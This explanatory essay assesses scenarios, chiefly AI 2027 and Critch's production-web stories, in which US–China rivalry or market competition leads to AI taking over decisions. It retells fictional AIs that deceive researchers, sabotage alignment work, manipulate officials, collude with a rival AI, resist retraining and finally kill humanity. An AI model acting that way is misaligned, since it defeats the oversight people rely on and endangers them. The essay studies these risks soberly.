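# Stories in which a US–China crisis leads to a rapid handover to AI, and how plausible their steps are

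## What does it mean to hand over to AI in a crisis?

A handover to AI is the transfer of important state or economic decisions to AI systems, to the point where people no longer make them in practice. Researchers and forecasters who worry about advanced AI have written several detailed stories of how this might happen, many of them driven by rivalry between the United States and China. The best known is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Others reach a similar end through commerce, such as Andrew Critch's story of a production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people.

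In the stories about a confrontation between states, leaders fear that a rival will get ahead, so they give AI systems authority they would otherwise withhold, and then they cannot take it back. Delegation, which means giving an AI system authority over one task or decision while keeping the power to revoke it, happens every day, and the harm is usually minor, such as a bad purchase. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation becomes a permanent loss only when people have no realistic way to restore their say. The loss is not permanent as long as they keep real decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Both steps in these stories therefore need support, because evidence that leaders delegate under pressure does not show that they will be unable to reverse the decision.

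### Three grades of handover

One example is the air defence of an American fleet off Taiwan during a standoff with China. The ships' radars track dozens of objects at once, including airliners, drones, Chinese fighters and possibly a missile. A missile flying a little under the speed of sound covers thirty kilometres in about a hundred seconds, and a person or a machine has to decide within that time whether to shoot.

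In the mildest grade the AI only gives advice, but people nearly always follow it. The system labels each object and recommends targets, and nothing leaves the launcher until an officer approves. This arrangement, in which a machine cannot act until a person says yes, goes by the name of a human in the loop. On paper the officer decides. If she has twenty seconds and a screen that the same system has drawn for her, she will tend to agree, and the decision has moved to the machine without anyone ordering the move. The tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion is known as automation bias. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, write that users of military command systems often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under great time pressure or where it is unclear who may intervene. Haste is not even necessary. They also describe a Starbucks promotion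 in South Korea in May 2026 that caused mass outrage, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. Seven people sat in a four-stage approval chain, and some reportedly signed without opening the attachments. (Someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it up for approval, so careful readers might have missed it too.)

A high rate of agreement proves little on its own, though, because it doesn't show whether an officer would catch the system's mistakes. If the system is right 99 times in 100, one who agrees with it those 99 times and catches the one error may be doing her job perfectly.

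Authority under veto goes further, because the system fires unless a person stops it. An officer who hesitates now permits a shot instead of preventing one. How useful her veto is depends on how many seconds she has, what she can see, and whether her superiors would forgive her for using it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats his judgement as a kind of disobedience and raises the question of whether AI-run weapons leave any room for it. The paper also suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep people in control. The American admiral, for example, is safer if a Chinese officer can still call off a Chinese missile battery.

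Authority is locked in once nobody can withdraw it. The fleet could reach that point through neglect, if its officers forget how to run an air defence by hand, or because the Chinese side has automated too and returning to human speed during the standoff would mean losing ships. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so authority passes to AI through small, apparently sensible decisions, without a coup. The worst case is a system that manages its own software and permissions, so that the off switch no longer works. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) places the threshold close to this point. It argues that sovereignty shifts when the most efficient decision-maker in an organisation also gains authority over irreversible decisions, access to critical resources, or the ability to widen its own powers.

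These locks are not equally strong. A year of drills would restore lost skills, and two navies that have both automated could in principle scale back together. A system that guards its own permissions may make the handover irreversible. In a civilian case recounted by Chin and colleagues, the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but quality fell in the harder cases and the company went back to hiring. Klarna could reverse course because there were people to hire and it was not under attack.

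Authority over an irreversible act can itself be reversible. A navy that lets an AI launch missiles cannot undo a launch, but it may well be able to take back that authority the next morning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. The government that built that system could presumably have dismantled it, even though it could not have undone a launch.

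In Chin and colleagues' account, control always belongs to someone in particular and at a particular level, so a locked-in air defence does not mean that Washington has handed over the war. They use the example of the *Titanic*, which could have lost four watertight compartments and probably still reached New York, but lost five. The handover stories similarly describe control passing to AI in many areas at once: AI research, weapons production, intelligence and the advice that reaches the president.

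### Misalignment, takeoff and the race

A handover need not be a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) says AI decision-makers could bring many benefits, but warns that they may sometimes make much worse choices than people would, even if they seem better on average. In most of the stories, the disaster comes from misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If the navy trained its air defence system in exercises that penalised losing a ship heavily and shooting down the wrong aircraft lightly, the system could pass every exercise and still be too ready to shoot at an airliner. A far more capable system could have goals that are further from what its makers intended and harder to detect, and it could understand that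 it does better by hiding them.

How long people have to notice depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, gives two ways to measure its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. The handover stories use the terms more loosely, and fast usually means months while slow means years or decades. A fast takeoff would tend towards a unipolar world, one with a single dominant AI-equipped power, because a rival two months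 behind might be unable to catch up. A slow one leaves more room for a multipolar world, in which several powers go on competing.

In an AI race, each side speeds up AI development because it fears the other will get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines this more precisely: a state is racing if its main aim in decisions about AI is to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) before anyone else. Racers expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the others can no longer resist. A state that didn't expect this would see coming second as a commercial setback, and would have little reason to hand anything over to AI.

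A great-power crisis is a confrontation between major states in which leaders think war is possible. It may end without fighting. In AI 2027 both sides move forces around Taiwan and nobody fires, although, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes, the scenario's contingency plans for strikes on data centres and chip factories "blur the line between economic denial and armed conflict". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives a reason why a race might become a crisis. Everyone outside an AGI project will see the AI as a threat, either to everyone because it is out of control, or to any adversary who builds more slowly because it is under control. The same text adds that if humanity loses control to AI, Washington loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. That ought to trouble a government tempted to automate in order to win.

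A race and a crisis differ in how much time they allow. A race puts laboratories and ministries under pressure over months, which leaves time for testing if anyone wants to do it, while a crisis puts commanders under pressure over days, or over a hundred seconds in the fleet's case.

### Four parts that conflict can play

A conflict, whether a race, a crisis or a war, can relate to a handover in four ways, and what we can learn from a story depends heavily on which one its writer had in mind.

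The crisis can cause the handover. Without the standoff, the admiral would have kept her officers in charge and never switched on the automated mode. If the crisis is the cause, diplomacy that prevents it also prevents the handover.

A crisis can be an *accelerant*, speeding up a handover that was already planned. For example, a navy might plan to automate by 2040, but a standoff leads it to bring the date forward to 2030 and cancel half the trials. Peace would have allowed ten more years of testing and alignment work, but it would not have prevented the handover.

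The crisis can be a *pretext used by the AI*. A misaligned system plays up the Chinese threat because frightened officers give it more to do. This requires an AI with its own aims and the skill to manipulate people, so it assumes more about the technology than the other relations do. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI uses the race with China "as an excuse" to get itself deployed more widely, though according to the scenario's summary the humans wanted to do this anyway. People can use the same pretext. Chin and colleagues warn that sellers of military AI may have exaggerated the threats that make it look necessary, and that talk of an AI race may be more rhetoric than reality.

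A handover can also happen without conflict. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how institutions could turn to AI decision-makers simply because cost-benefit analysis favors them, without anyone intending harm. As the AIs' work becomes too difficult for people to check, the institutions bring in AI auditors and so rely on AI even more. The production web is another story of this kind.

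One way to tell the four apart is to ask for the counterfactual effect of the crisis, which is how much likelier a handover is with the crisis than without it:

effect by date *t* = P(handover by *t* with the crisis) − P(handover by *t* without it)

If conflict is the cause, the last term is close to zero whatever the date. If conflict is absent from the story, the two terms are equal. If conflict is an accelerant, the difference between the terms changes with *t*. With invented numbers, the chance of a handover by 2030 might be 40 per cent with a crisis and 10 per cent without, while the chance by 2060 is 80 per cent either way. The crisis then adds thirty points by 2030 and none by 2060, so people who disagree about its effect could both be right if they mean different dates. If conflict is a pretext, its effect depends on whether the AI would have found another argument that worked as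 well.

The comparison has to hold the state of AI fixed, because rapid progress in AI could both frighten a rival and make a handover more tempting. A crisis and a handover might then arrive together without one causing the other. A single story can also use conflict twice, first as a reason for handing over that people find for themselves and later as one that the AI gives them.

### What kind of claim a scenario makes

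AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess that aims at predictive accuracy, but also calls it "one of many possible futures" and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go. It draws on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies or AIs in a crisis. It treats its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the later part, which includes the handover.

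The title *AI 2027* misleads people, because 2027 was the year its writers thought most likely for AGI (their mode), and their medians were somewhat later. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long worried about loss of control, attributes this gap to the scenario being "unrealistically smooth". Some odd event will probably get in the way, but each particular odd event is unlikely, so the most likely single story contains none of them. Suppose there are ten possible disruptions, each independent and with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of no disruption is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance of one named disruption and no other is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 per cent. The smooth story is therefore nine times as likely as any story with exactly one named disruption, even though there is about a 65 per cent chance that at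 least one disruption occurs.

Each added detail, such as a named power station, a stolen file or a committee vote, makes a story easier to picture and so can make it seem more likely, but it can only lower the odds that the whole story comes true. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the forecasters' material for AI 2027 in a livelier style. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, says in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that they took what they thought would happen and "tried to make it engaging". They succeeded, but that has no bearing on whether a president would really put an AI in charge of a fleet.

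Scenarios are also useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues (whose text was mostly drafted by language models, then checked and revised by RAND researchers) recommend treating AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, as something worth preparing for because it is plausible, consequential and demanding, even if it is improbable. Planning scenarios work best in sets. Centre for Future Generations picked the five in *The future of AI* partly for their variety, and they range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. *A 2032 takeoff story* starts from the same world as AI 2027, but its companies spend 2026 to 2028 competing for users and data, and the takeoff comes years later.

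A good scenario also makes clear which assumptions its outcome depends on. In AI 2027, the AI that automates research reasons in a code that people cannot read, which is a large part of why nobody can prove in time that it is misaligned. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first such systems might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

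## How does the handover happen in AI 2027?

In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a real chance of controlling their own future. Nobody in the story decides to give up that control, but a company, a committee, a president and a group of generals each hand some authority to an AI system, most of them with China in mind.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors (Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean) invented the name OpenBrain for the story's leading American laboratory because they did not want to single out a real company. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research and uses each system to build the next, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 1.5, a week of research with AI improves the company's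 algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. So in June 2027, with a multiplier of 10, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast as it otherwise would.

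### China steals Agent-2

In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, which comes from a mix of smuggled, older and home-produced chips. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. He starts to merge the country's AI research into one project under DeepCent, with a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some party members already want to blockade or invade Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

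OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government in February 2027. Officials care most about its hacking, because the model is only a little worse at it than the best humans and thousands of copies can work at once. Somebody brings up nationalising the company, but the President listens to his advisers from the technology industry, leaves OpenBrain in private hands and adds some security conditions to its defence contract.

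The conditions come too late, because the Chinese leadership has also recognised how valuable Agent-2 is and orders its spies to steal it. Using an insider's administrator access, the thieves copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in the data centre's traffic, and finish in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects the theft anyway, and the company tells the White House.

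The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. This is the closest the race ending comes to a great-power crisis, and its first effect is to increase human control. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and supervises the company more closely. The crisis contributes to the handover only later and indirectly, because from then on Chinese infiltration is what OpenBrain and the government fear most.

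### OpenBrain gives its security to Agent-4

By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute much, though research would still slow by half without them. About 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write and test the code, and a person who suggests an experiment often hears that the AIs ran it three weeks ago. The company also starts to ask Agent-3 how to allocate resources and how to handle the government. Managers doubt its advice at first, but doubt it less as its short-term suggestions work out. They follow the advice because it is useful, and China has no direct part in this.

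The White House makes its main choice in August, when the President decides to concentrate on winning the race with China. OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and American companies together have 70 per cent, against 10 per cent for China. AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent. China is two months behind, which at OpenBrain's speed amounts to about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. Before deciding, the President asks whether it is safe to connect the AI systems to military command networks, and OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. Beijing would like an arms control treaty, since it expects to lose the race, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

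The government also prepares for a threat to America's lead. Besides the plan for strikes on Chinese data centres, it drafts a plan to take computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. A smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

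Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and thinking roughly 50 times as fast, so each copy does about a year of work every week. The company lets Agent-4 handle its cybersecurity because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. The threat from China plays a larger part in this transfer than in any other inside the company. This transfer may also be the worst, because OpenBrain now depends on Agent-4 for the security it would need to contain Agent-4.

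### The committee votes 6–4

AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's misalignment to fairly ordinary flaws in its training, which mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewarded honesty, but except on subjects with checkable answers, it could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 has a strong drive to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats its instructions much as a chief executive might treat tiresome regulations. It has no reason to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it keeps looking obedient, and it intends to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

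The company finds some evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internals also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Either finding could be a quirk. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, and the company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

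In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it lightly, which removes the warning signs without fixing the underlying problem.

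China is the main argument for continuing, but AI 2027's summary mentions that the executives and defence officials who make the decision have another motive, since they would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

Agent-5 follows in November, in 400,000 copies, and is excellent at office politics. It shows the committee how, with more autonomy, it could do defence research, launch untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race decisively. OpenBrain grants it that autonomy. DeepCent has now fallen three months behind. The General Secretary fears America could soon overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

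Within a month, the argument against stopping has changed from China being close to China falling behind. People who draw the same conclusion from a narrow lead and a growing one will never find a good moment to stop. I think real governments are quite capable of reasoning this way, and that this is more believable than a version in which the President miscalculates the size of the lead.

### Advisers, generals and robots

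By December 2027 cabinet members, leading members of Congress and military commanders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours a day. It gives better advice than any aide. It also brokers political favours, for example by telling an official what a senator would like in return for her support. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always follow its recommendations. This is still the mildest grade of handover, but it now covers a whole government. The older AIs that are supposed to watch Agent-5 no longer provide any check on it.

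In 2028 the armed forces give AI more control. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's AIs to build terrifying weapons, including hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons to resist them. The commanders are uneasy about taking people out of the loop, but they do it. In Beijing, China's AIs persuade their own side in the same way.

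Both governments then create special economic zones, where they waive many regulations and an AI acts as central planner. Displaced workers move there for very high pay and build factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double about once a year, but it grows faster because it can trade with the human economy, which doubles about every twenty years. For comparison, AI 2027 points out that the cars a modern factory turns out in under a year weigh about as much as the factory itself.

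By 2029 both countries have drone swarms, new missiles and new interceptors. With a great deal of help from the AIs, their leaders agree to end the buildup. Under the agreement, which the AIs propose, each country replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. Consensus-1 instead combines the aims of the two misaligned systems it replaces. It waits until mid-2030, when the robots need the land that people live on, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

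### From accelerant to pretext

In this ending, the United States and China sign a peace treaty without ever going to war. The treaty completes the handover because it leaves a single AI with no rival.

Until the autumn of 2027, rivalry with China speeds up AI development, but OpenBrain would have automated its research even without DeepCent, because it also has American competitors and the technology works. The rivalry's largest effect may be on the committee's October vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, which two members could have reversed by changing sides. Without a Chinese rival, the committee might have stopped using Agent-4, but that would have prevented the handover only if OpenBrain had used the time to build something safer.

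From November onwards, Agent-5 increasingly uses the rivalry as a pretext for gaining autonomy. It offers the committee victory over China and warns the generals about Chinese weapons. By early 2028 DeepCent's latest model, DeepCent-2, has recognised what Agent-5 is doing, and the two have agreed to support each other against the humans. They then arm their two countries against each other. The warnings may still be true, since each country does build new weapons, which gives the other's generals a reason to do the same.

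The authors believe the story in AI 2027 would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoid making it able to talk anyone into anything. That seems fair for the steps up to 2028, because the people involved already want to believe that the system is safe and that China is dangerous. The secret pact between the two AIs is less plausible. The authors suggest that the AIs could enforce it by jointly designing a successor that is bound to carry it out, but they explain much less about how the two would find each other and negotiate without being noticed by two hostile security services.

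### The slowdown ending

The alternative ending of AI 2027 starts from the same committee meeting, with the Chinese project still two months behind, but the members vote 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and their own fear of misalignment. So even in AI 2027, having a Chinese project that close does not guarantee that the committee votes to continue.

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then question frozen versions of the model from successive weeks separately about its earlier work, and their lies contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inside of an AI system and was hiding the method, because people could have used it to align the next model. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in plain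 English, so it cannot plot without somebody noticing. This requirement lowers its multiplier to 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

By December 2027 the United States has lost its lead, as the majority feared in the other ending. But the President has meanwhile used the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

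In both endings, the White House had drafted that plan in August, before the vote. Opponents of a slowdown told the committee that only sabotage or a treaty could protect the lead, but they were wrong even by the story's own numbers. A pause would have been dangerous, but it would not necessarily have meant losing. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about how well technical alignment work goes. If Safer-1's successors had taken two years instead of a few months, extra computing power would not have been enough.

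The rivalry gets worse. China sees that it may soon fall too far behind America to ever catch up, wants both sides to slow down, and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss pausing AI development, merging the two projects or creating an international inspectorate. Engineers think they could verify an agreement, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, so they reach no deal.

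In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It sets out three strategies: hold back, race for a crushing advantage, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". By then, American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40 per cent. Both countries open special economic zones, and OpenBrain starts converting a tenth of America's car factories to make robots. The factories should produce about 100,000 robots a month at first and a million by the middle of the year. The Pentagon gets first priority.

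Many decisions are the same in both endings of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending too, the Americans turn down a mutual slowdown, and both countries arm their AIs and let them run new factories. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is so close. Unlike in the race ending, OpenBrain has replaced a system whose reasoning it could not read and centralised its computing power under a committee whose members can all see one another's conversations with the AI.

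AIs also steer the peace talks. At a summit in June 2028, American delegates wear earpieces connected to the new model, Safer-4, while the Chinese carry laptops connected to DeepCent-2. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources of outer space. Safer-4 accepts and reports everything to the White House, while Beijing hears only about a decoy treaty. Two years later, pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup brings down the Communist Party. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name and takes its direction from Washington.

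For China this is a complete handover, and a disastrous one for its leaders. They trusted DeepCent-2 because they thought falling further behind was too dangerous, and they ran an American-designed test of its loyalty on data centres that it probably controlled. The American case is less clear, because the Oversight Committee still has an AI that obeys it. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives that power back to voters. But even in the happier ending, the committee has also agreed to Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty. The United States cannot withdraw that authority, because Consensus-1 puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it.

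### How they wrote it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, and it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee vote and looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control, which took several more attempts. They do not recommend either ending.

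The authors used the tabletop exercises and readers' comments in writing these drafts. They think the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about this subject. Kokotajlo had also written a shorter scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is improbable. He also says the overall timeline was close to co-author Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. The authors' medians moved to later dates afterwards.

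AI 2027 warns twice that its forecast becomes less certain, first at the end of 2026. Up to then, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so small errors in the forecast compound. In the story, AI goes from the level of a good research engineer to better than all humans at everything within 2027, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. At the slow end, the President who hears about Agent-2 would have left office before anyone had to decide about superintelligence, and a two-month lead would matter little.

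AI 2027 gives its second warning just before the committee votes. From that point, its story depends on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Agent-5's rise, the military step and the Consensus-1 deal all come after this warning.

### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their story's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

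Some of the results are close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. In the scenario, the best AI solves 85 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by mid-2025, and the real figure was 74.5 per cent. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

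Six months later, reality looked closer to the story. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace.

Their forecasts have also moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the story has one in March 2027. Their expected dates slipped later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. They now forecast the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for it had come forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update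 brought the dates slightly closer. The third author, Brendan Halstead, is more cautious and gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance by January 2030. Since August, all these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The AI Futures Project, the authors' non-profit organisation, wants a slowdown. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, with more transparency from the laboratories and power spread across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date is a recommendation and does not replace the group's forecasts.

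The pace figures mostly measure technology and money, so they are weak evidence of whether governments will behave as they do in the story. The story's record on China is mixed. Lifland and colleagues find that DeepCent's six-month lag was about right, since the real gap is around seven months, and they still consider 12 per cent a reasonable guess for China's share of computing power. But they say that "China Wakes Up", the chapter in which Beijing merges its AI companies, has not yet happened. They are not China experts, though they think they would probably have heard. The theft of Agent-2 is not due until February 2027. The story may overstate how well companies would be protected against such a theft, because Lifland and colleagues judge that OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026.

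The larger surprise is how close the American companies are to each other. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found a lead of zero to two months. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) rewrites the scenario with two American rivals only a month behind. If that is closer to the truth, a committee that wanted to pause in October 2027 would have to worry about American competitors before DeepCent. A president can use the law to deal with them, as he does in the slowdown ending, but he would have to be willing to shut down several of the most valuable companies in the country.

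## How do the production-web stories reach a handover without a war?

A company that has close competitors in its own country may automate just as fast without a foreign rival. Andrew Critch built his production-web stories on that kind of pressure. Critch, an AI researcher who had once worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York, posted them on 31 March 2021, four years before AI 2027. In all of them humanity dies out, although no country goes to war and no single person, company or AI system is to blame. (The second half of the post contains faster stories, some of them about accidental wars.)

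### Management first, engineers first, and banks that adapt

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch 2021) begins with several technology companies selling software that reads a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do almost all of their work, including settling quarrels among the staff, and companies that don't use it begin to fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals, so they trade more and more with one another, in materials, property, construction and utilities. Some run factories whose robots can build almost anything. One company then adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, with very generous retirement packages,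 and the production web they form can run without any outside company.

People have little reason to complain, because the production web sells them many goods cheaply. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A lawsuit would fail, because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

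In another version, programmers lose their jobs before managers do. Coding assistants replace engineers at every level up to chief technology officer, and some companies use the assistants to build automated negotiators. Management software comes later, and the plot is the same after that.

In the version where banks adapt, some of them automate so that they can handle the companies' transactions. Regulators also try harder, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how it will benefit society. But some countries ask for less to attract the companies, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules or lose importance. Some people eventually appeal to their governments to shut the web down, but the governments leave it running because they find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies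 on them to survive.

In this version, reversing the handover after it has happened would mean war. Although the companies never seized power, authority is locked in because too many people would suffer if the companies stopped operating.

The three versions differ in their actors and order of events, but in all of them companies that automate beat companies that don't, and people gradually lose control. None contains a great-power crisis. States do compete when the banks adapt, but for investment, and a government that keeps strict rules risks decline rather than military defeat.

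### A process that doesn't depend on who takes each step

Critch calls this kind of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Many agents take part, and the process tends to reach the same end whichever of them performs each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the way, and that person can change several times during the walk. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by persuading her alone.

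A robust process usually has a control loop, which corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat turns the heating back on when a room cools. In the production web, competition makes these corrections. Suppose a furniture maker keeps its human managers because the owner likes them. They take a week to answer an offer that an automated rival answers in a minute, so customers and investors move to the rival. Whether the owner then automates, sells the firm, or lets it shrink, automated firms end up making a larger share of furniture, even if nobody intended that.

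Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would be enough, because another could take over its role. He thinks people should also reduce the competitive pressure, though he leaves open how much would be tolerable.

The strength of the loop depends on how much companies lose by being slow. A review published under Critch's post objects that the companies in his story always make the most efficient change available, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may rebel. Critch himself cites policy research that found races to the top as well as to the bottom, varying by industry. A hospital that replaced its doctors too early could lose patients to a slower competitor.

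### How long it might take

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Automated firms start with 5 per cent of output and grow by 15 per cent a year, while all other firms grow by 3 per cent. After *t* years the automated share is

share = (0.05 × 1.15ᵗ) / (0.05 × 1.15ᵗ + 0.95 × 1.03ᵗ)

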